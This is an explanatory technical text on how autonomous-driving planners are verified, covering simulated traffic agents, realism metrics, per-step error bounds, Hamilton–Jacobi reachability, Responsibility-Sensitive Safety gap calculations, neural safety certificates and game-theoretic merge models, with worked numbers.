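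A third approach, self-play, does without human examples. Copies of one policy share the road and learn by trial and error to reach their goals without crashing. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, used agents of all these kinds to test the same planners in 1,000 busy scenarios. A run scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and otherwise up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping:

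| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Self-play traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24.0 | 30.4 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| SMART, learned from human driving | 27.7 | 36.2 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| Self-play | 46.7 | 48.5 | 59.5 | 38.8 |

The self-play planner beats SMART by 19 points in IDM traffic but by only one point in replayed traffic. It does best among copies of itself, the agents it trained with, where it causes almost no collisions. In IDM traffic its collision rate is about ten times higher, and 100 billion steps of training did not eliminate the difference. An engineer who verified this planner only among copies of itself would greatly underestimate its failure probability.

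Newer generative simulators extend this work to situations that recorded drives rarely contain. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns dashcam videos into simulations that a planner can drive through. It explains that these situations remain rare in fleet data because each extra hour of driving adds mostly common cases, and it gives the example of work zones with temporary signs, closed lanes and people directing traffic by hand. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives some of the surrounding road users written roles, which instruction-following agents act out. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to steer the simulated traffic.

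All three can reveal failures that would take years to appear in ordinary traffic. But choosing a role for an agent doesn't establish how often real people behave that way, and without that frequency, a failure found in simulation can't be used to estimate the probability of failure.

Other generative simulators also produce camera images, so engineers can test a car's vision along with its planning. For *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), fifteen specialists watched videos of 60 scenarios and rated the simulator's physical realism at 4.5 out of 5. Viewers can tell whether a car moves plausibly, but they can't distinguish a simulator in which drivers cut in on 2% of trips from one in which they do so on 6%.

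### How realism is measured

The standard test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, described in Waymo's *Sim Agents*. A simulator receives one second of a recorded scene and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For features such as speed, distance to the nearest road user and distance to the road edge, the scoring program makes a histogram of the simulated values. The likelihood of the real value is the share of the histogram in its bin, so the score is high if real drivers did something that was common in the simulations. The program averages these likelihoods over road users and moments, and combines the features with fixed weights.

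Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, July 2026) lists scores of 0.399 for agents that keep a constant velocity, about 0.785 for the leading learned models, and 0.833 for the real recording. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.787 for their model, which they trained with the challenge's score as its reward. Hand-written rules do less well. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for the rule-based simulator SUMO on the 2024 version of the score.

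These results show progress in imitating ordinary driving, but they provide almost no information about rare behaviour. If a dangerous manoeuvre occurs in one of every 1,000 eight-second runs, a perfect simulator has only about a 3% chance of producing it in 32 attempts, and the real recording will almost never contain it. If a simulator fails completely in one scenario in 10,000, its average score falls by about 0.00008, a quarter of the standard error that Ahmadi and colleagues give for their validation score. An engineer trying to bound a failure probability of one in a million needs to know about such scenarios.

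The way the score treats collisions adds to the problem. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse points out that collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score, but the score records only whether each happened. She added artificial collisions to recorded human driving. One collision in each of the 32 runs cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while a collision at every moment of a single run barely changed it.

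She also found apparent collisions in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories, almost certainly because of errors in the data. A policy that copied the human drivers exactly but never collided or left the road scored only 0.72, because it didn't reproduce those errors. A high score doesn't guarantee few crashes either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART had the highest realism score of the models compared, but a worse collision rate than the self-play policies. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that the leading scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the metric.

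The challenge also doesn't test how simulated road users react to unfamiliar driving software, which is what matters most for verification. Waymo requires the tested car and the other road users to be separate components, so that in principle new driving software could replace the simulated car. But during scoring, the entrant's simulator controls both. Zhang and colleagues observe that it can coordinate them to avoid collisions, because the car is certain to do what the simulator predicts. With unfamiliar driving software, those predictions could be wrong.

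### From an error in one step to an error in the result

To find the error in the failure probability, the engineer needs a limit on how wrong the agent model can be at each step, since a realism score can't be converted into that error. The two natural ways to state this limit lead to very different results.

One is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and modelled probabilities of any set of actions. If a pedestrian steps out with probability 10.1% at some moment and the model has 10.0%, the distance is 0.001. Suppose the distance is at most η at every step, whatever has happened so far. It is then possible to run a real and a simulated pedestrian side by side, with chance events matched so that the two act alike with probability at least 1−η at each step. As long as they act alike, the car is in the same situation in both runs and responds in the same way.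 The probability that the runs part at some point in T steps is at most Tη, and if they never part, either both end in a violation or neither does. Therefore:

|true failure probability − simulated failure probability| ≤ Tη

A ten-second encounter in steps of a tenth of a second has T = 100. With η = 0.001 the uncertainty is 0.1, so a simulated failure probability of 1 in 10,000 is consistent with a true one of about 10%. The actual error can come close to this bound. Suppose real pedestrians lunge in front of the car with probability 0.001 at each step, every lunge ends in a collision, and the model omits lunging. The true failure probability over 100 steps is then 9.5%, but the simulation includes none of these collisions.

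η would have to be at most 10⁻⁸ to support a failure probability of one in a million this way. By the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, showing that a lunge is that rare would take 300 million observations of the same situation with no lunge.

The other way is to limit the ratio of the probabilities. Suppose that at every step, the true probability of each action is at most 1+η times the modelled one. Of the factors that make up a trajectory's probability, only the pedestrian's differ between reality and the model, so the true probability of any trajectory is at most (1+η)^T times the modelled one. Adding up all the trajectories that violate the specification gives:

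true failure probability ≤ (1+η)^T × simulated failure probability

With η = 0.01 and T = 100, the factor is 2.7, so if the simulated failure probability is one in a million, the true probability is at most 2.7 in a million. With the same η, the first bound would allow an error of 1, so the true probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

The ratio condition is more useful for rare failures because the allowed error shrinks with the failure probability. But it is much harder to check, because it must hold for every action. If people sometimes do something to which the model gives zero probability, no finite factor is large enough. Replay fails the condition for this reason, since it gives zero probability to everything except what happened in the log. Even for an action that the model includes, measuring its frequency to within about 1% takes about 10,000 occurrences. If people do it once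 in 1,000 opportunities, that requires 10 million observations in one kind of situation.

Small errors also compound quickly. If the true probabilities can exceed the modelled ones by 10% at each step, the true probability of a 100-step sequence can be nearly 14,000 times the modelled one. Engineers can reduce this factor by counting only the steps at which the other agent makes a decision. A simulated pedestrian who decides every 0.3 seconds makes about 33 decisions in ten seconds, which lowers the factor to about 23.

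Both conditions concern the situations the tested car creates. A model accurate to within 1% around human-driven cars may be far less accurate around a car that brakes unusually early, so neither bound can be relied on until someone has measured the model's error around the tested car.

### Testing the model where the system will operate

The same reasoning applies to errors in other parts of a simulation, such as the sensors. In a simulated highway test, *REINS* added random noise to what the planners observed. At the highest noise level, the collision rate rose from 5.7% to 8.1% for one planner and from 12.8% to 19.9% for the other. The test did not cover other errors that a real camera system can produce, such as hidden vehicles or mistaken identities.

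Peper and colleagues check whether a camera's errors in a new environment still lie inside the intervals used to compute the bound ε. If the errors lie inside all the intervals with probability 1−γ, the bound holds in the new environment with that probability.

They first tried this on a simulated agent that must reach a waypoint without hitting a wall, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. They divided the area into 576 tiles and recorded 200 estimates in each. The resulting model guaranteed a success probability of at least 69% from the far corner and 84% from a start near the goal. These guarantees are very cautious, since every run succeeded in four validation tests with unchanged noise. Those results put the true success rate above 99.4% with 99% confidence, while the model guaranteed only 58%.

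Peper and colleagues then shifted the position estimates in ten further tests, which lowered the success rate to between 3% and 51%. The median probability that a tile's behaviour still fitted its intervals was between 65% and 78% in the unchanged environment and zero in all ten shifted ones. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. They left out smaller shifts because they could not conclusively label them as inside or outside the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect a moderate decline.

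The median also can't replace 1−γ. The guarantee requires every tile to fit at once, and because the method assesses the tiles independently, the probability of that is the product of their individual probabilities. If the new data covered 100 tiles with a median of 78%, the product would be less than 1 in 200,000. The median is therefore useful for detecting a change in the environment, but it doesn't extend the bound to the new environment.

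Wider intervals are more likely to cover the new environment, but they include more bad cases for the model checker to find, so the guaranteed safety falls. The guarantee also depends on the size of the tiles. In a small comparison on the waypoint task, halving their width raised the guaranteed probability of success from 4% to 99.98%, with no change to the agent.

In the second experiment, a camera estimates the position of a small car that must build up speed to climb a hill. The model had 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, and gave a guaranteed probability of 99.91% that the car would reach the top. That figure applies to the easiest starts, such as when the car is already well up the slope and at full speed.

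An engineer could use the same method for people by replacing the camera's errors with a pedestrian's choices. The crossing needs at least five variables: the position and speed of the car, the position and speed of the pedestrian, and the time the pedestrian has waited. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 100,000 tiles, so collecting 100 observations per tile would take 10 million observations. Even then, if a choice never occurred in a tile, the engineer could conclude only that its probability there is below about 3%, by the 3/n rule.

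## Can safety be guaranteed against the worst the other agents could do?

In worst-case verification, the engineer states only what the other agents can do, such as run at up to 3 m/s or brake at up to 8 m/s², and checks whether any behaviour within those limits could make the system violate its specification. If none could, the specification holds as long as the agents stay within the limits, and the engineer does not need to estimate how often pedestrians step out.

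### Collision avoidance as a pursuit game

The usual approach treats the encounter as a game in which one player controls the system under test and tries to avoid a collision, while the other controls everyone else and tries to cause one. Few drivers try to crash, but a car that can escape one who does can also escape a careless driver whose car has the same speed and brakes. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, finds every state from which the first player can avoid a collision whatever the second does. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, illustrate it with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart.

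The safety margin l(x) measures how far a state x is from a violation. For the aircraft, it is the distance between them minus five miles. A state with a large margin can still be unsafe, because the aircraft may be closing too fast to turn away, so the engineer also needs a value function, V. This is the smallest margin that will occur over the horizon if the first player does everything possible to keep the margin large and the second does everything possible to reduce it. If V is two miles, the first pilot can keep the aircraft at least seven miles apart over the horizon, whatever the other pilot does. The safe set contains every state with V above zero. From any other state, the second player can force a violation.

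A computer can calculate V backwards from the end of the encounter. With no time left, V equals l. At each earlier step k it is

V(x, k) = min{ l(x), max over a of min over b of V(x′, k+1) }

where a is the action of the system under test, b is the other agent's action, and x′ is the state they produce. For each a, the other agent picks the b that leads to the lowest value. The system then picks the a for which that lowest value is highest. Taking the minimum with l(x) ensures that a violation still counts if the two sides later move apart.

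As the time step shrinks to zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max over a of min over b of ∇V · f(x, a, b) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x)

Time t runs from a negative starting value to 0, the end of the encounter. The function f gives the rate at which the state changes under the two actions, and the gradient ∇V gives how fast V changes with each part of the state. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. If this is negative even when the system does its best, the other agent can still reduce the margin, so V is lower when more time remains. If it is positive, the equation uses zero instead, because extra time can't raise the smallest margin.

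The other agent has the advantage of knowing a when it picks b, though it can't foresee later actions. This is useful when people react to the car, because the guarantee covers every reaction within the limits, including those nobody has yet observed.

Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that well-known versions of the theorem used to derive a safe set from V omit necessary conditions. One is that the effects of the other agent's actions must form a range without gaps. An agent that can only steer hard left or hard right doesn't meet this condition. When the conditions don't hold, a state where V is exactly zero may be wrongly classified as safe or unsafe. The researchers don't regard this as an immediate concern for practitioners.

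### How much distance does the worst case require?

For two cars in one lane, the problem is simple enough to solve by hand. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, did so as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate during that time, and then brakes at no less than a fixed rate. The gap it needs is

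d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during the delay. The rear car brakes at b_r or more, and the front car brakes at b_f at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

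Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a delay of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² from the start. The rear car covers 15.25 metres during the delay, reaches 31 m/s and takes another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the required gap d is 79.1 metres. The value function V is the actual gap minus d. If the cars start 100 metres apart, V is about 21 metres, and they can't come closer than that.

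The result is sensitive to the two braking rates:

| Hardest braking assumed in front | Braking assured behind | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 79 m |
| No limit | 4 m/s² | 135 m |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 39 m |

Reducing the assumed maximum braking of the car in front from 8 to 6 m/s² shortens the required gap by almost a quarter. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane of cars at the shorter gap carries about 1,650 cars an hour instead of 1,280. But if the car in front does brake at 8 m/s², a car following at 60 metres could hit it at 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. Without an assumed limit on braking, the rear car has to treat every car in front as if it were already standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

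The last row shows that much of the conservatism comes from uncertainty about the system under test. If the engineer can guarantee that the rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap halves without any new assumption about other drivers. Track tests can support such a guarantee, at least for a given road surface.

The proof also covers a journey of any length. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. No collision can occur in that period, and the same argument applies to every later period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to confirm that the rules for motion along the lane prevent collisions.

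Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can handle many cars because it considers them one at a time. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on the autonomous car's acceleration, and staying within the lowest limit satisfies all of them. This approach would fail if the rules also required the autonomous car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, since it might have to brake for the car in front at the same moment.

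### The cost of a grid

Most encounters have no such formula, so a computer has to store V at points on a grid. If two position coordinates and a speed describe each of two vehicles, the grid has six dimensions. With 100 points in each dimension, it has 100⁶, or 10¹², points, which fill four terabytes at four bytes each. Adding a third vehicle would multiply the storage by a million.

Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, measured how far a fast graphics processor can take this method:

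| Dimensions | Points in each | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 9 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 920,000 | 16 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 220 ms |

At the rate in the last row, 10¹² cells would take about nine hours. This estimate is optimistic, because each cell needs more work in six dimensions and the processor has far too little memory. The speed in three and four dimensions is still valuable, because a car could recompute a small safe set as it drives if the road becomes slippery and the one computed in advance is no longer right. But 31 points spread over 100 metres are more than 3 metres apart, which is too coarse to place a pedestrian at the kerb.

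Engineers can sometimes split a large problem into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues describe an exact way to do this for some systems, including a ten-dimensional model of a drone. Another method treats some variables as if the adversary controlled them, which removes dimensions but makes the safe set smaller than it needs to be.

A grid also introduces errors between its points. To account for them, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on V instead of a single estimate. Declaring a state safe only when the lower bound is positive protects against the grid's errors.

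### Accurate and certified value functions

A neural network can replace the grid. In the best-known method, DeepReach, the network takes a state and a time and outputs V. Training reduces the amount by which this output fails to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation at sampled states. *ConDR* (2026) points out that the result is exact only in the limit where that error vanishes everywhere, and therefore trains the network to overestimate the danger, so that the unsafe region it learns should contain the true one.

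A small average error does not guarantee safety. An error of 0.1 metres is harmless where the true value of V is 20 metres, but where it is −0.05 metres, the same error can make an unsafe state look safe. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) also says that a safety certificate must never admit an unsafe state, however accurate it is on average.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) present a method for high-dimensional systems in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. They train a network on short windows of time, working backwards and freezing each window before moving to the earlier one. They look for good actions by comparing the predicted values after extreme ones, such as full left and full right. Their largest test has 80 dimensions and a known exact solution. The network's mean squared error was only 0.023, but it misclassified 2.1% of the states that should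 have counted as failures, so the result is evidence of accuracy and not a certificate of safety.

For two smaller systems, they also measured how much of the learned safe set they could certify. They used the method of *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), which samples states from the claimed safe set and simulates what happens from each. If too many fail, the engineer can keep only states where the predicted V exceeds some threshold above zero. Feng and colleagues required a violation rate of at most 1%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰:

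| Test | Method | States claimed safe | States verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars in a narrow passage | Reinforcement learning | 13.19% | 0% |
| Two cars in a narrow passage | Feng and colleagues | 4.99% | 3.76% |
| Drone flying through a gate | Reinforcement learning | 67.67% | 0% |
| Drone flying through a gate | Earlier equation-based network | 2.06% | 0% |
| Drone flying through a gate | Feng and colleagues | 3.73% | 3.65% |

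The verified shares are small mainly because failure is unavoidable from most random states, such as when a car is already heading for an obstacle at high speed. But the method that labeled the most states safe had none that could be verified.

Verified states can also fail. In the narrow passage, Feng and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations from ordinary starting positions, all verified at the 1% level, and 286 failed, or about 1 in 350. The two cars coordinate in this test, so it provides no evidence about uncooperative drivers.

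Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use sampling to decide when a drone should trust a learned policy. In their simulated race, the drone must overtake an opponent and reach a gate first. The positions and velocities of both drones make up 12 dimensions. The method first simulates pairs of nearby starting states under the same controls and records how far apart they drift. To certify a region, it runs the learned policy from the centre and checks that the drone would still stay safe and reach its target after allowing for the largest recorded drift. The number of samples comes from the formula

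N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of quantities to estimate. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and m = 1, N is about 158. With 99.9% confidence, the probability that a sampled state is unsafe but certified is then at most 10%. For a probability of one in a million, the same formula gives about 16 million samples.

When the drone is outside the certified region, the method draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge and runs simulations from 158 starting points inside it. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and tests new starting points, repeating this until a whole batch succeeds. If the drone is outside this ball too, a conventional controller tries to steer it back. That controller has no safety guarantee and was active in 38% of the steps in a timing test.

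The 10% bound is also weaker than it appears. It applies to states drawn from the sampling distribution, and Smith and colleagues note that the states in an actual race may be distributed differently. They estimate the drift separately for each time step, and covering all 30 steps at once would take about 740 samples by their formula. Most importantly, the opponent follows one fixed controller that heads aggressively for the gate. The result is therefore a statistical bound for that opponent and no longer covers every possible opponent.

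One way to restore some of that protection is to simulate without disturbances and then allow for the worst ones separately. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) does this with a known limit on how far disturbances can push the vehicle off its predicted path. The approach is sound if the limit is right, but a person's possible paths spread out much faster than a drone's do in wind.

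A network can also be verified without relying on samples. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a method that searches for states where the network breaks the required conditions and retrains it on them. An optimisation program then tries to prove that no such states remain. If it succeeds, the proof covers every state in the region, including rare ones that sampling would miss. But the method learns its model of the system's motion from sampled data, so the proof applies only to that model, and any error in the model has to be bounded separately.

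### Overriding unsafe actions during operation

A value function can also protect a system while it operates. A safety filter allows the planner's proposed actions while V is well above zero. When V is near zero, the filter replaces them with the action that keeps V as high as possible. Weekly and Bayen see this as a way to use learned planners whose worst behaviour nobody can certify. The engineer then has to verify only the filter, its model of the vehicle and the limits it assumes for other agents.

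Many filters use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h(x) that is positive inside a chosen safe set and zero on its boundary, and the system may take only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h gets smaller, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property called forward invariance.

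In the car-following case, the engineer can define h as the actual gap minus the required gap d, and let h fall by at most half its value per second. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the front car begins to brake at 8 m/s². The rear car must then brake at 2.4 m/s² or more if the gap is 100 metres, and at 3.6 m/s² or more if the gap is 79.1 metres. If the planner proposes weaker braking, the filter substitutes the closest acceptable rate.

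This works only if an acceptable action always exists, which is often the hardest thing to establish. One does exist here, because braking at 4 m/s² makes h grow by 3 metres per second even while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) treats barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability as two ways to build the same kind of certificate. Reachability finds the largest safe set under the assumed limits. A barrier function written by hand takes much less computation but may exclude some safe states.

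Feng and colleagues combined a learned value function with a barrier-type filter for small race cars. In simulation, an intentionally weak planner hit the edge of the track in about half of its runs without the filter and in none with it. But by the 3/n rule, 50 collision-free runs of 40 seconds only bound the collision probability at about 6% per run. On a real track, the filtered car completed ten laps without a collision, while the unfiltered car had three collisions in its first lap. These tests included no other cars, so the filter had to handle drift, delay and modelling errors but not other drivers.

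*Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees* (Margapuri, Kazanjian and Kosaraju, 2025) extends barrier functions to several agents. Each pair of agents has its own function, based on the distance between them, plus a term that depends on whether their actions move them apart. In simulations with three agents, giving this term more weight reduced the share of runs with a violation from 20% to 14%.

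Random disturbances can still cause violations, so the method adds a bound from simulation. The system is run 50 times, and a violation is counted whenever the normalised safety margin falls below 0.1. The upper bound, with 90% confidence, is the observed violation rate plus a statistical allowance. With 50 runs, the allowance is at least 14 percentage points, even if there are no violations. The exact binomial method would give a bound of 4.5% for 50 runs with no violations. In the experiments, the average violation rates were between 2.8% and 10.2% and the allowances were about 15 to 16 points, so the upper bounds were roughly 18% to 26%.

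These figures are far too high for road traffic, and more runs would lower only the allowance, not the violation rate. The experiment also computes all the agents' actions together, which an engineer can do for a fleet of warehouse robots but not for the pedestrians and drivers around a car.

### The car that cannot move

If the limits assumed on other agents' behaviour are too wide, no useful action can be guaranteed safe. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 metre from a car's path, and the engineer assumes only that people move at up to 3 m/s. The pedestrian can be in front of the car within a third of a second. If they step out when the car is 0.4 seconds away, and the car takes half a second to respond, it will hit them before it begins to brake. This is true at any speed, so the car can never pass with a guarantee of safety.

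Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about motorways. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it, and observe that a car surrounded by other cars has no such action. The car could be sure of never being surrounded only if it stayed off the road.

Experiments with robot arms show a milder form of the problem. In *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a value function for arms that share a workspace without knowing each other's policies. When two arms carried objects without a safety constraint, 68 of 100 runs succeeded and 32 ended in a collision. With the constraint, 85 runs succeeded, none had a collision, and 15 ended with neither success nor a collision. With five arms, each holding a cup upright, 57 runs succeeded, 4 had a collision and 39 ended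 with neither. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to tighter constraints and a greater risk of entanglement. They also report longer paths, which they attribute to assuming that the other arms are adversaries.

Under RSS, a car need not prepare for everything that other people are physically able to do, because drivers may rely on others to behave reasonably. This principle comes from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The RSS rules include "Right-of-way is given, not taken" and extra caution where the view is limited. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the rules as a social arrangement in which drivers must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively.

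A modest assumption can be enough to let the car move. If a pedestrian at the kerb needs at least one second to get into the car's path, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay can pass at up to 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. At that speed it needs 6 metres to stop and also travels 6 metres in one second. If the car is more than 6 metres away when the pedestrian starts moving, it can stop in time, and if it is closer, its front will have passed before the pedestrian reaches its path.

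Engineers can also narrow the assumed limits on people's behavior by modeling them as pursuing their own goals instead of seeking a collision, or by using past data to draw a region that will probably contain their next movement. RSS leaves the choice to regulators, who would have to set values that suit local habits, such as the hardest braking a driver must expect from the car in front.

RSS also changes the safety specification. It guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, so the car could still be in one. To bound the probability of any collision, the engineer has to add the probability that someone exceeds the assumed limits and the probability that the car's own sensors or brakes fail. For the first, about 30,000 recorded hard stops with none above 6 m/s² would show that no more than 1 in 10,000 exceeds that rate. This is far easier than estimating the probability of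 every possible trajectory.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target for the sensors of one death per billion hours of driving. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to check this, partly because at least two independent subsystems detect each object. But if fog or glare makes both fail at once, multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to combining several versions of a program by vote.

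How the car drives may also affect how often other people exceed the limits. A 79-metre gap encourages other drivers to cut in, as they may do with cautious taxis, and each cut-in leaves the car closer to the vehicle in front than its guarantee allows. Under RSS, a reckless driver would be responsible for any resulting crash, but the crash would still count towards the car's failure probability.

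## What can be proved when the other agents pursue goals of their own?

Drivers joining a motorway usually want to merge quickly without hitting anyone, and a proof that treats them as attackers ignores this. Game theory can describe agents with any goals, and researchers have built verification tools for games that also involve chance. The collision probability these tools can prove depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about the other driver.

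### Two cars reach a merge

In an invented example, a self-driving car and a human driver arrive together at a point where two lanes become one. Each has to go or wait without knowing what the other is about to do. The engineer has upper limits on the probability of a collision:

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Car waits | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Even if both wait, they aren't entirely safe, because they may then set off at the same moment. All the figures are far higher than they would be on a real road, to keep the arithmetic simple.

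This is a small concurrent stochastic game, a Markov decision process in which several players choose their actions at the same time. The probabilities of the next state depend on the combination of actions.

Suppose first that the driver wants a collision. If the car always goes, the driver goes too, and the risk is 0.20. If the car always waits, the driver also waits, and the risk is 0.02. The car can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it goes with probability p, the risk is

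0.20p + 0.002(1−p) when the driver goes, and

0.002p + 0.02(1−p) when the driver waits.

As p grows, the upper line rises and the lower one falls. They meet at p = 1/12, where both equal 0.0185. Any other p gives the driver a better option. If the driver also goes with probability 1/12, the risk is 0.0185 whatever the car does. This is the value of the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

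Randomising works only if the driver can't see the car's choice before committing. A hostile driver who watches the car's first movement can still force a risk of 0.02. The continuous worst-case games also assume that the other agent knows the system's action before choosing its own.

Now suppose both want to avoid a collision. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. "Car goes, driver waits" is an equilibrium with a risk of 0.002, because either player would raise the risk by switching alone. "Driver goes, car waits" is another. In a third equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/12, and the risk is 0.0185. Each faces the same risk whichever action it picks, so neither has a reason to change. Knowing that the players share a goal and are in equilibrium is therefore not enough to prove a lower risk than the figure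 for a hostile driver.

*Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) gives a similar example in its study of games where payoffs depend on what players expect of each other. Its model of a vehicle and a pedestrian at a crossing always has an equilibrium in which the vehicle keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. For some payoffs, it also has one in which both choose at random.

Verification tools usually report the equilibrium with the best total outcome for the players, which in this example has a risk of 0.002. The engineer can rely on that number only if both sides have a way to know which equilibrium they are in, such as a priority rule. If each side instead guesses and goes half the time, the risk is 0.056, three times the risk computed for a hostile agent.

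Who has priority also matters. If the car has priority and the driver fails to yield with probability r, the risk is 0.002 + 0.198r, which exceeds 0.0185 once r exceeds 1/12. If the driver has priority and the car waits, the risk can't exceed 0.02, even if the driver ignores the rule completely. The two arrangements look equally safe in equilibrium, but the worst-case risk is ten times as high when the car has priority.

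| Proven limit | Car's policy | What the engineer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Always wait | The collision limits in the table are correct |
| 0.0185 | Go with probability 1/12 | Also, the driver can't see the car's choice in time to use it |
| 0.002 | Follow the priority rule | The collision limits are correct, and the driver knows the rule and follows it |

### How a model checker computes the risk

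A real merge takes many steps, and the two sides can speed up, slow down or change their minds at each one. A model checker handles this by value iteration. It gives every unsafe state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. For each state that isn't already unsafe, it then builds a table like the one above, in which each entry is the average value of the next state under that pair of actions:

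entry(a, b) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a, b) × V(s′)

The value of this small game becomes the new value of the state. After k rounds, V is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps when the car plays to minimise it and the other player plays to maximise it.

PRISM-games, the main tool for concurrent stochastic games, works this way. According to *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020), it solves each zero-sum table by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. When the players have separate goals, it searches for the table's Nash equilibria instead. The results are exact when the number of steps is fixed and approximate when it is unlimited.

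The approximation can be dangerous. Tools commonly stop when the values have almost stopped changing, but this rule doesn't guarantee any precision, as Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) point out in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*. Suppose a car drives on indefinitely with a collision probability of 1 in 10 million at each step. The first round changes the value by only 10⁻⁷, so a tool that stops at changes below 10⁻⁶ would report a risk of 10⁻⁷, although the true probability of an eventual collision is 1. Because the values start at zero and rise, stopping early always underestimates the risk. Grobelna and colleagues supply a bounded version of value iteration, which also approaches the answer from above and stops when the two bounds are close. An engineer can also avoid the problem by fixing the horizon, which is natural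 for a single merge.

### Letting nature choose the probabilities

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* extends these games to transition probabilities known only to lie within an interval, as in an interval Markov decision process. An imaginary player, "nature", picks the worst values the intervals allow.

Nature's choice is easy to compute. Suppose that when both cars go at the merge, there are three possible next states:

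| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Another close encounter | 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Clear road | 0 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.62 |

Nature starts from the lower ends, which add up to 0.80, and has 0.20 left to distribute. It gives as much of this as it can to the collision, then to the close encounter, and gives the rest to the clear road. The risk is 0.18 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.20, the figure in the original table. The model checker repeats this for every pair of actions before solving each state's game.

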